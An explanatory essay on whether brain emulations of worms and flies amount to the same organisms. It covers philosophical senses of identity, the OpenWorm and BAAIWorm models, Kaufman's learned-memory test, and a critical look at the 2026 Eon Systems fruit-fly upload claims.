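# Can a simulated organism be the same organism as the biological one?

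## What "the same organism" can mean

Neuroscientists have mapped the complete nervous systems of a few small animals, including the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They use these maps to build computer models, some of which drive a virtual body that crawls or walks. In an article for the Allen Institute, *how far are we from human brain simulation*, Muir (2026) writes that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years. In March 2026, a company announced that it had already uploaded a fly. If a program walks and grooms like a fruit fly, is it a fruit fly?

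Before the maps existed, the philosopher Daniel Dennett urged researchers in *Why Not the Whole Iguana?* (1978) to model a complete simple creature, even an invented one, instead of one slice of human thinking. Barbara Webb, who builds robot models of animals, asked in the subtitle of *Animals Versus Animats* (2009) why not model the real iguana. She argued that researchers have to study behaviour in terms of the problems that real animals face in real environments. The choice matters here because an invented iguana has no original, so nobody can ask whether the model is the same animal. A model of a real fly has several candidates for its original, including a particular fly, a typical fly and the species.

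### Several questions in one

Researchers could film one female fly walking and train an artificial neural network to move a virtual fly's legs in the same way. The virtual fly would walk like the real one, but no part of the network would correspond to any neuron in the real fly. If the match held for every input, the program and the fly would have behavioural equivalence (the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside) without sharing a mechanism.

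A more ambitious team could copy her neurons and the signals that pass between them. The mechanism would then match too, at least down to the level of neurons, but people could still disagree about whether the program feels anything when virtual sugar touches its virtual leg. Even if it has a feeling exactly like hers, that alone would not make it the same fly, because a sister in the next vial may also have such a feeling and is still a different fly.

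Suppose someone became convinced that the program was this fly, living on after her death. It would have no genes and lay no eggs, so a biologist who thinks of a species as a breeding lineage would have to say that the fly had left her species. Her sister belongs to the species but is a different individual with her own habits. The kinds of sameness therefore can't be ranked so that each one includes all those below it.

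Philosophers have terms for two meanings of "the same". Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. The fly in the vial today is numerically identical to the fly that was there yesterday, even if she lost a bristle overnight. Qualitative identity means being exactly alike in some set of properties, as two coins from one mint may be, though they are still two things. Likeness alone, however close, does not establish numerical identity.

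Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 Whole Brain Emulation roadmap uses these distinctions in its criteria for a successful brain emulation. It has separate entries for a model that shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, one that resembles a particular brain more than any other, one that has the same kind of subjective states, and one that continues the original mind as numerically the same person or as a "surviving continuer". For animals, the test at the individual level is whether it is possible to recognise the particular, familiar animal. Sandberg and Bostrom also remark that an atom-for-atom copy of a brain would appear to meet every criterion except, possibly, the one for personal identity.

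How good a model looks also depends on which original it is compared with. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* defines "fidelity" as the match between the model's behaviour and that of either the original individual or stereotyped brains. A model could do well by one measure and badly by the other. For example, a program that behaves like an average fly may not closely match any individual fly.

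### What a mind would need

A phenomenal state, such as pain, is one that feels like something to the creature in it. People disagree about whether flies have any such states, so the question is whether the program has them if the fly does.

Functionalists think a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On their view, pain is the state that damage typically causes and that then leads to withdrawal, guarding and learning, whether it occurs in nerve cells or silicon. Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on properties of living matter that running a program does not supply. In well-known thought experiments, functionalists imagine replacing neurons with chips, and biological naturalists imagine a computer that runs an exact simulation of a brain.

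The philosopher Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, orders the main positions from least to most demanding. Behaviourists hold that anything with the same dispositions to behave has the same mind. Pelczar's recent example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 judged a chatbot to be a person by talking to it. Input-output functionalists, such as David Lewis and David Armstrong, look at how the states of a brain's motor neurons depend on the earlier states of its sensory neurons, and ignore the wiring in between. Mainstream functionalists, the largest group today, also count that wiring, down to the processing in individual neurons. The most demanding are those Pelczar calls organicists, among them Ned Block, who hold that only a biological organism can have a mind comparable to ours.

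Pelczar is writing about human minds, but the line also applies to the fly if a fly has a mind.

| View | What has to match | Program with a fly's behaviour and different wiring | Program with a fly's neuron-level organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Dispositions to behave | Same mind | Same mind, if it behaves the same |
| Input-output functionalism | How motor neurons depend on sensory neurons | Same mind, if the match holds at those neurons | Same mind |
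| Mainstream functionalism | Processing throughout the brain | No mind, or a doubtful case | Same mind |
| Organicism | Processing by the biological means that living brains use | No mind | No mind |

The views require different evidence. A behaviourist can decide whether the simulation is the same organism by testing what the program does, while a mainstream functionalist has to inspect the model's internal workings. An organicist can conclude that it isn't the same organism just from knowing that it runs on a computer.

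Biological naturalism belongs near the organicist end, though people arrive there for different reasons. Pelczar distinguishes Block's view from that of Rosa Cao, who suspects that only biological material can carry out the functions a mind requires. If engineers built something non-biological that carried out those functions, that would remove Cao's reason for doubt but not Block's. Pelczar, who argues for a version of input-output functionalism, identifies thinking with input-output properties but claims only that feeling accompanies those properties as a matter of natural law. The question of whether a simulation has the same mind may therefore need two answers, one for what the creature knows and wants and another for what it feels.

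Dennett (1987), in *Eliminate the Middletoad!*, used research on how toads catch prey to show that an animal's behaviour and its wiring can support different conclusions about whether it has an inner life. The neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert had traced the circuit and found that the toad turns when cells that respond to prey off to one side fire together with cells that respond to movement. Dennett thinks such an account is a bad reason to conclude, as its readers tend to, that the toad has no inner life, since wiring is all that anyone will ever find in a human head either. He argues that the better evidence against an inner life is that the toad goes on striking at dummy targets indefinitely and never learns. If toads learned that someone was fooling them and took countermeasures, they would still seem to have an inner life even after we had a complete wiring diagram. An organicist would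 reject Dennett's weighing of the evidence, but it shows that explaining a behaviour mechanically is different from explaining away an experience.

### Simulation, emulation, duplication

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing the other machine's low-level functions. They use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that mimics its internal causal dynamics.

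A footnote gives a stricter version. At time t, the brain has state x(t), receives input I and produces output O(t). A rule f updates the state, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into output, so O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

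Suppose, for example, that a lamp turns on or off every second, controlled by a switch inside it that flips between two positions. A model that flips between 0 and 1 emulates the lamp. Another model counts the seconds without end and lights up on even numbers. It blinks exactly as the lamp does, but its endless count can't be relabelled as a switch with two positions.

The strict version is hard to apply to brains because even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated fly would then only have to do something the original fly might have done, even if she did something else.

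Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction in their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns to write in that person's style and express their views. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would instead find the memory trace or report that there was none. The model fails because a diary contains far less information than anyone would need to determine the state of the brain behind it.

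A film of a walking fly is a diary in this sense, and a program that learned from the film may go wrong in situations the film doesn't cover. The diary model fails on behaviour as well as on mechanism, so it shows only that a match over a limited range of situations may not hold beyond that range. It leaves open whether a system could match a fly's behaviour in every situation and still work quite differently inside, as the counting lamp does.

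Duplication requires more than emulation. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) says that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and works by the same relevant causal processes. The paper illustrates the difference with a model of a forest fire, a grid in which each cell holds a 0 for bare ground, a 1 for a tree or a 2 for a burning tree. At every step, a tree next to a burning tree catches fire, and a burning tree turns into bare ground. On a computer, the grid can follow the course of a real fire without any cell getting hot, whereas a duplicate of the fire would be a second stand of burning trees.

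By these definitions, a digital emulation of a fly's brain is still a simulation. The rule it shares with the brain is mathematical, and the chip that runs it has no ions flowing through membranes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares ordinary AI to glass crystal, which imitates a diamond's sparkle, and brain emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. The comparison calls for care because a laboratory diamond is made of carbon, like a mined one, which makes it a duplicate rather than a simulation.

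A further question is how much a duplicate must share with the original. John Searle, the best-known biological naturalist, wrote of machines with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". Brinz points out that copying all of a brain's causal powers would mean copying every memory in it, and requires only the powers relevant to the phenomenon under study. An artificial heart counts as a duplicate on this account, although it is not a heart of the natural kind. Everybody can agree on which powers are relevant to pumping blood, but functionalists and biological naturalists disagree about which are relevant to feeling.

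### The level of detail

Calling a model an emulation requires naming a level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in the computer's memory and what the processor does with them, but not the electronics. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. One of the coarser levels is the spiking neural network, in which each neuron sums its inputs and fires. The next finer level adds ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane, and the one after that adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. A model may emulate a brain at the level of spikes but only simulate what goes on inside each cell.

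Whether a coarse level is good enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale dynamics do not depend on small-scale details. Lasers have this property, so engineers can predict how a laser behaves without following its atoms, but turbulent fluids do not. A coarse model of a brain can be an emulation only if brains also have some level below which the details can be left out. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap put the likely level somewhere between spiking networks and the chemistry of small molecules, though two participants hoped for something coarser and two suspected that protein complexes would matter. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question as unresolved, and as one for experiment.

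### Connectomes and the minimum for an emulation

Most of the models start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses (the contact points for signals) between them. Making one destroys the animal's brain. Researchers fix the dead tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices often a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which yields about a petabyte of images per cubic millimetre. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the places where it has split one cell or merged two, and this proofreading takes the most labour. The cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The images show where neurons touch, but very little about which transmitter a neuron releases,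 which receptors the receiving neuron has, or which ion channels each has. Modellers have to get synapse strength and cell excitability from other measurements, or guess them.

A connectome is therefore necessary for an emulation and not enough for one. In a summary on the survey's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set out what they call a minimal brain emulation. It has to

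- cover approximately all the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- include the diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single spot without shape, and
- run on the timescale of neuronal spikes.

A model that meets these conditions counts as a candidate emulation. How closely it matches the animal is measured separately. Philip Shiu, one of the five authors, holds equity in Eon Systems, the company behind the 2026 fly announcement, and the authors disclose this.

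The list leaves out the fly's body, hormones and learning. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sets a stricter standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which must have neurons divided into several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. He judges that no existing model is fully accurate biologically. Neither standard includes feeling. Zanichelli and colleagues state in their preface that they do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not examine their criteria for mind and personal identity.

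Even the term "whole brain" depends on a chosen threshold. The first version of the survey defined a whole-brain recording as one that captured more than 90 percent of the neurons at the same time. The later release raised the threshold to 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Under the newer definition, a recording of a fly with about 140,000 neurons can still miss up to 7,000 of them, and the definition does not specify which. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, no experiment has recorded any animal's brain on that scale while distinguishing every neuron and every spike. The closest attempts reach about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in the worm.

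## OpenWorm and later attempts to simulate a worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a transparent animal about a millimetre long that lives in soil and eats bacteria. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed it as a laboratory animal in 1963, and in 1986 his Cambridge colleague John White published a map of its whole nervous system. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerve to muscle and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current pass directly between cells. White's group pieced the map together from several worms. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand in coloured pen on printed micrographs.

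The hermaphrodite, much the more common of the worm's two sexes, has 302 neurons (some recent counts give 300). Any modern computer can handle that many, so the worm looked like the obvious first animal to simulate in full. According to a history kept by OpenWorm, the best-known such project, groups in Oregon and Tokyo planned complete models in the late 1990s, but neither finished.

A team at Hiroshima University got further around 2004, with a virtual worm that backed away when someone poked its head. The team knew which neurons connect but not the connection weights. A weight is a number that gives the strength of a connection, positive if one neuron excites the next and negative if it inhibits it. The team used a machine-learning algorithm to search for weights that produced the right reaction. Jeff Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating" in his online review of these projects, *Whole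 Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (jefftk, 2011). The algorithm chose the weights because they made the virtual worm back away, and a real worm's weights may be quite different.

### OpenWorm

On New Year's Day 2010, the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. A year later he founded OpenWorm with Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, and Matteo Cantarelli, another engineer. Volunteers do most of the work, and all the code is public. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) gives the first long-term goal as reproducing the behaviour of the wild-type worm, the standard form without laboratory mutations, in a variety of environments. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti and colleagues, 2014) describes the aim as a framework for building a family of worm models rather than one definitive worm. The project therefore set out to match a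 type of worm rather than a particular animal.

The simulation's two main parts are c302, a program that computes the activity of neurons and muscles, and Sibernetic, which models the body as a mass of particles moving through fluid or gel. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes how they fit together. The modellers set the neurons' voltages by hand, and c302 uses them to calculate the electrical activity of each muscle cell and then its calcium level. Sibernetic converts the calcium levels into contractions and adds these up to get the body's changing shape, which the team can compare with videos of real worms.

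Users of c302 choose how much detail each neuron gets. The simplest models are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which sum their inputs, lose charge over time and spike at a threshold. The most detailed models include each neuron's full branching shape and several kinds of ion channel. They need measurements of those channels, but experimenters have recorded from only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm fills in the others from related channels in other animals.

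In one simulation of crawling, the modellers had to supply much of what made it work. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, modelled 39 neurons and the 96 muscle cells of the body wall. Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so the modellers made them all equal, and they assumed which synapses excite and which inhibit. They kept one pair of command neurons switched on, because those neurons are active whenever a real worm moves forwards. They also injected rhythmic pulses of current into the head muscles and the first motor neurons, to replace a rhythm generator that they supposed the worm has. For five seconds, waves of muscle activity then travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm.

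The injected pulses set the rhythm, and the wiring passed the wave along with help from an extra excitatory link that the modellers added between neighbouring neurons. This link imitated an effect in living worms, where a bend in one stretch of the body excites the motor neuron behind it. Gleeson and colleagues list all these assumptions and say that the signs of the synapses need experimental testing.

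The full simulation also lacked sensory feedback from the body. In 2018, c302 sent signals to Sibernetic but received none back, though the team was working on a return path. If the virtual worm had run into an obstacle, its neurons would have kept sending the same commands. The review *The embodied brain* (2026) explains that real behaviour depends on this feedback because an animal's movement keeps changing what it senses.

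OpenWorm's worm could crawl, but it could not find food by smell or learn. Larson told CNN in 2015 that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to its goal. Ten years later, a researcher who works on simulating the worm wrote in Asterisk's *We can, must and will simulate nematode brains* that a lack of data had kept OpenWorm from making substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation since 2015.

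### What the wiring leaves out

While OpenWorm relied mostly on the anatomy of dead worms, David Dalrymple started Nemaload at MIT to collect data from living ones. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram from which someone has removed the component symbols and "left only the wires". He planned to use optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons, to disturb single neurons thousands of times and record how the others responded. In 2011 he gave a 99.8 percent probability that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 2020. He left the project in 2012.

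The forum post *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021), by niconiconi, subtitled "No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years", treated this history as discouraging for brain emulation in general. Dalrymple replied in the comments. He admitted that he had overrated the microscopes and machine learning of 2012, but said he had been even more overconfident that other people would continue the work. He had raised on the order of $100,000 when the project needed about $1 million, and he thought very few people had worked towards uploading a worm between 2014 and 2017. If he is right, the lack of progress is weaker evidence that the problem is hard than the subtitle suggests.

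The data he wanted are still mostly missing. Two connections that look alike in an electron micrograph may have opposite effects. Anatomists have tried to estimate a synapse's strength by counting the consecutive slices it spans, but size is only a proxy for its effect. By default, c302 treats a synapse as inhibitory if the sending neuron releases the transmitter GABA and as excitatory otherwise. The crawling circuit doesn't fit this rule. It contains motor neurons that don't release GABA, and the modellers had to assume that each of them excites one group of cells and inhibits another.

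Most of the worm's neurons also work differently from the spiking cells in standard brain models. Only a few seem to fire all-or-nothing spikes. In the others, the voltage varies continuously, and their synapses release more or less transmitter as it changes. Integrate-and-fire neurons model these cells poorly, so c302 offers continuously transmitting synapses as an alternative.

Other signals bypass the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that can reach cells with no synapse from the sender, if those cells have a matching receptor. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes neuropeptides. Smaller molecules, such as tyramine, can act in a similar way. *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*, a Neuroscience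 News article, describes an MIT study of worms steering by smell, in which worms without tyramine got stuck in reverse or failed to carry out the turn they had planned.

In 2023, Randi and colleagues published an experiment close to the one Dalrymple had wanted, for the neurons in the worm's head. They activated neurons one at a time with light and watched the others for a rise in calcium, which accompanies activity. They measured 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the possible pairs among 302 neurons, counting each direction separately. According to Zanichelli and colleagues' summary, the signals often did not follow the paths expected from the anatomy. Many of the fast connections depended on dense-core vesicles, the packets from which neurons release neuropeptides.

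The speed matters because biologists usually think of neuropeptides as slow, shifting an animal's general state over minutes or hours. A model of a few seconds of crawling could leave out such slow effects and lose little accuracy. But if peptides also carry fast signals between neurons, a model with correct wiring and synapse strengths would still get some of the signalling wrong. It would then fail as an emulation at the level of neurons, even if it reproduced the worm's crawling perfectly.

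### BAAIWorm and later models

BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center published in December 2024, has the feedback from body to neurons that OpenWorm lacked. The virtual worm senses an attractive chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, the muscles bend the body, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. It zigzags towards the chemical, as real worms do. This is the only behaviour the model reproduces. *Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) had already included feedback from the body, letting outside forces on a simulated body alter the activity of 279 model neurons.

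BAAIWorm has fewer neurons, 136, but each is far more detailed, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and worked out the settings for the others by grouping them by function. They used an optimisation procedure to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, but did not hold each synapse strictly to what biologists know about its transmitter.

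This is the Hiroshima method with a much harder target, because the weights have to reproduce neural activity as well as a movement. The fit is rough. The team compared how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together in the model and in the worm, and the mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. BAAIWorm also includes fewer than half of the neurons, so it falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal brain emulation.

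Other groups model the worm without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. A network trained on so many animals is not a copy of any single worm, however good its predictions become. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a worm moved from a recording of its neurons that was not used in training. To make the problem manageable, the modellers assume that each neuron is independent of the others once the behaviour is known. This may work well for predicting movement, but it leaves out the interactions between neurons that an emulation would have to reproduce.

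Even good predictions of behaviour may not reveal the mechanism. Worms switch between crawling forwards and backwards at seemingly random moments. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* surveys earlier models of this switching. One model switches by chance, and another produces similar statistics from a chaotic but deterministic network. Because different internal structures can give the same output, which biologists call degeneracy, nobody can pick the right model by watching the worm switch.

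*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) moves worm models onto a chip designed to imitate neurons, but still lists the lack of complete biological ground truth among the main barriers to neural simulation. The Transmitter's essay *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm for "a first actual attempt" at modeling a brain from its molecules up.

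### The learned-memory test

In 2014, news stories announced that scientists had uploaded a worm. The scientists had a wheeled robot running a network based on the worm's connectome, with every connection weight apparently set to +1 or −1. Kaufman objected in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that nobody had measured the weights in any individual worm, so no particular worm had been uploaded. He also pointed out that real worms can learn to associate a certain temperature with food and then seek out that temperature. They grow no new neurons or connections in the process, so Kaufman reasoned that they must be changing the strengths of their existing connections.

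Kaufman proposed a test based on this. Experimenters would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus one way and a second group to respond the opposite way, then scan both groups and run the scans as simulations. If each simulated worm responded as its original did, the scan would have captured something the original learned. He also wanted the simulated worms to be able to learn new responses in the same way.

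Crawling can't show whether a simulation matches a particular worm, because all healthy worms crawl. A generic model that crawls well matches every worm equally, including those nobody scanned. A learned response depends on what happened to a particular animal, and training two groups of worms in opposite ways keeps a generic model from passing by luck. Suppose the modellers receive ten scans without knowing which training each worm had. A generic model with one built-in preference would match only the worms in one group, and someone guessing by coin toss would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries.

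Passing the test would not show which worm the simulation was copied from, since two worms with the same training should respond the same way. Experimenters could narrow down the candidates by teaching each worm its own combination of smells and temperatures. But even a perfect score would show only that the copy resembles its original in what it learned, which is qualitative identity in one respect. It would not make the copy numerically the same worm, and several copies made from one scan would all pass.

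The test also doesn't show whether the worm or its copy experiences anything. A copy that seeks out 20 degrees has the worm's learned preference, but the worm itself may never have felt anything about that temperature. Dennett counted the toad's failure to learn as evidence against an inner life, so he would presumably be more impressed by a copy that kept learning than by one that only crawled. Learning would be evidence of an inner life in both the worm and the copy, but an organicist would accept it only for the worm.

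In the comments on the 2021 post, readers argued about the same question for human uploads. Benjamin Spiegel suggested that consciousness might need some unknown X besides the computation of neurons. RomanS replied that if a machine behaves like him, it is him. With worms, the disagreement starts with whether the original is conscious, which both men could take for granted about a human.

Nobody appears to have carried out the test. Training the worm is routine, and the memory seems to last in its physical structure, since worms that had learned to react to a smell still did so after researchers froze and revived them. But experimenters have no reliable way to scan dead tissue for the changed connection strengths. If part of the memory lies in neuropeptide signalling, a scan of the synapses alone would miss that part. Kaufman had expected someone to pass the test by about 2021, but that year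 he wrote that the field was "nowhere near on track".

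## The fruit fly that was announced as uploaded in March 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, which has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. A couple of days later, on 8 March, the chief executive posted a thread on X, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), which called the result "a real uploaded animal" and claimed "91% behavior accuracy".

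The company's technical account, published on 10 March, is much more cautious. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) describes the fly as an integration of existing brain and body models, and states that it does not prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover everything a fly does.

### The brain model

Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, developed the brain model in the video with university colleagues before he joined the company. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which replaces every neuron in FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. That version had 127,400 neurons, and Eon now gives the number as about 140,000, with roughly 50 million synaptic connections. All the neurons have the same threshold,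 resting voltage and speed of response, and differ only in how they connect and in whether they excite or inhibit others.

The weight of a connection is the number of synapses in it, multiplied by 0.275 millivolts and by +1 or −1. The sign comes from software that uses the electron micrographs to predict which transmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's synapses appear to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory. It treats all other neurons as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

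For a single neuron with voltage v, the model uses the equation

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here V_rest is the resting voltage of −52 mV, T is a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), and g is the input from other neurons. The input fades according to dg/dt = −g/τ, where τ is 5 ms. When another neuron fires, g jumps by the weight of the connection after a delay of 1.8 ms. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and cannot respond for 2.2 ms.

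Suppose a resting neuron receives 100 synapses from one excitatory neuron. The weight is 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV, so when the excitatory neuron fires, g jumps from 0 to 27.5. Over the next millisecond, v rises by about 27.5/20 = 1.4 mV, to −50.6 mV, while g falls by 27.5/5 = 5.5, to 22. In the following millisecond, v rises by only (22 − 1.4)/20 = 1.0 mV, because the input is weaker and the neuron has begun to leak. The voltage peaks near −47.7 mV after about 9 ms and then falls, so the receiving neuron doesn't fire. If two such excitatory neurons fire at the same moment, the rise doubles and the receiving neuron fires.

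Shiu and colleagues took almost all these numbers from earlier work on flies. The exception is the 0.275 mV per synapse, which they adjusted until sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 percent of its maximum. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the tube a fly eats through.

### Where the 91 percent comes from

Eon does not explain the figure of 91 percent in its technical post, but the same number appears in the 2024 paper. Shiu and colleagues were able to check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91 percent agreed. The predictions were about particular neurons, for example that a certain type responds to sugar, or that silencing it will make a fly less likely to drink. The model had no body at the time. Eon has published no comparison of the virtual fly's walking and grooming with a real fly's, although the term "behavior accuracy"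 suggests one.

One experiment tested most of the 164 predictions. The team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the flies lifted their proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the flies do this, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. Its predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent.

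That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 types had any effect, and answering "no effect" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model picked out 10 of those 14 with a single false alarm, which is better evidence for it. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment is 84 percent.

The 101 out of 106 is also the most likely source of a second figure in the press, 95 percent. Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", in a passage reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, and he made clear that this model had no body. Futurism then applied the 95 percent to the motor behaviour "of the simulated fly", which did not yet exist in 2024.

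### From virtual dust to moving legs

Eon connected the brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints, which another group had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. The program runs the brain for 15 ms, passes its output to the body, runs the body for 15 ms, sends the body's sensory data back to the brain, and then repeats the cycle.

When virtual dust collects on the fly, the program activates the antennae's touch-sensitive neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads through the simulated wiring and may reach certain descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from a fly's brain towards its body. If it does, the program starts a grooming controller, separate software that sweeps the front legs over the antennae. The movement changes the sensory input, and the next exchange begins.

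Feeding works in a similar way. Sugar on the virtual legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and if the activity reaches MN9, the fly eats. For walking, the program reads two kinds of descending neuron for steering and another for forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the Eon Systems team says these work in groups rather than each controlling a single behaviour. The team also concedes that 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours.

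In a living fly, descending neurons lead into the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. According to the LessWrong essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, about 15,000 neurons there turn a command such as "forward" into coordinated steps. Eon's simulated fly has none of these neurons. Its steps come from controllers that the team says were trained to imitate walking flies. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the training as deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for approaching a target. Either way, the leg movements do not come from the connectome.

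Eon's team defends the shortcut by pointing out that the positions of a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake are enough to predict a lot about where it will go, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict the fly's path. But the shortcut leaves out part of the fly's nervous system, which matters a great deal if the question is whether the program is a fly.

Vision comes from another model, which covers 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. Its makers built it from the fly's wiring and trained it on a task. They acknowledged in Machine Learning for Science (2024) that it leaves out neuromodulation and electrical synapses, among other things. Eon feeds its output into the brain model but calls the resulting activity "decorative" because it does not yet influence the fly's behaviour much. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly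 has not been uploaded*, the glowing neurons beside the fly in the video show activity from this visual model. If so, most of the neural activity viewers saw had little to do with the fly's behaviour.

| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Connections and numbers of synapses | The fly's wiring |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Software predictions from the micrographs |
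| Threshold, resting voltage and timing | Earlier studies, with one value for all neurons |
| Effect of a single synapse | Chosen by the modellers to fit feeding |
| How strongly taste and dust drive sensory neurons | Set by hand |
| How descending neurons change speed and direction | Set by hand |
| Visual system | Wiring plus training on a task |
| Leg movements in walking | Training to imitate real flies |
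| Shape of the body | X-ray scan of a different fly |

### How it measures up as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal brain emulation is the easier standard to meet, and the brain model comes close. The model includes approximately all the brain's neurons, represents them as point neurons, and runs on the timescale of spikes. It follows the connectome synapse by synapse, but it uses synapse counts in place of measured synaptic strengths and omits gap junctions, which the micrographs do not show. Shiu and colleagues warn that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and that its precise timing may be wrong.

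The model does worst on the diversity of cell types. A fly's brain contains thousands of cell types, but the model gives them all the same electrical properties. A dopamine neuron may change how other cells respond for some time, but the model treats it as another source of brief excitation. This doesn't seem to count as including the diversity of cell types, so the model probably falls just short of the minimum. Of the features Schons's stricter standard requires, it has the virtual body but lacks changing connections, interacting chemical signals and neurons with several compartments.

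Eon's team lists other things the virtual fly lacks. A hungry fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar, and a fly's responses depend on arousal, mating and what it has recently sensed. The virtual fly has almost none of these internal states and no hormones. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and Andregg mentioned in his original thread that it can't form long-term memories. It would therefore fail the part of Kaufman's test that requires a simulated animal to learn something new. Nobody has tested the other part, whether the program has kept anything the scanned fly had learned.

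The simulated fly also has a small range of behaviour. The video shows it walking, steering, grooming and feeding. Neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon has not yet connected this activity to the body. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that the fly also does not fly.

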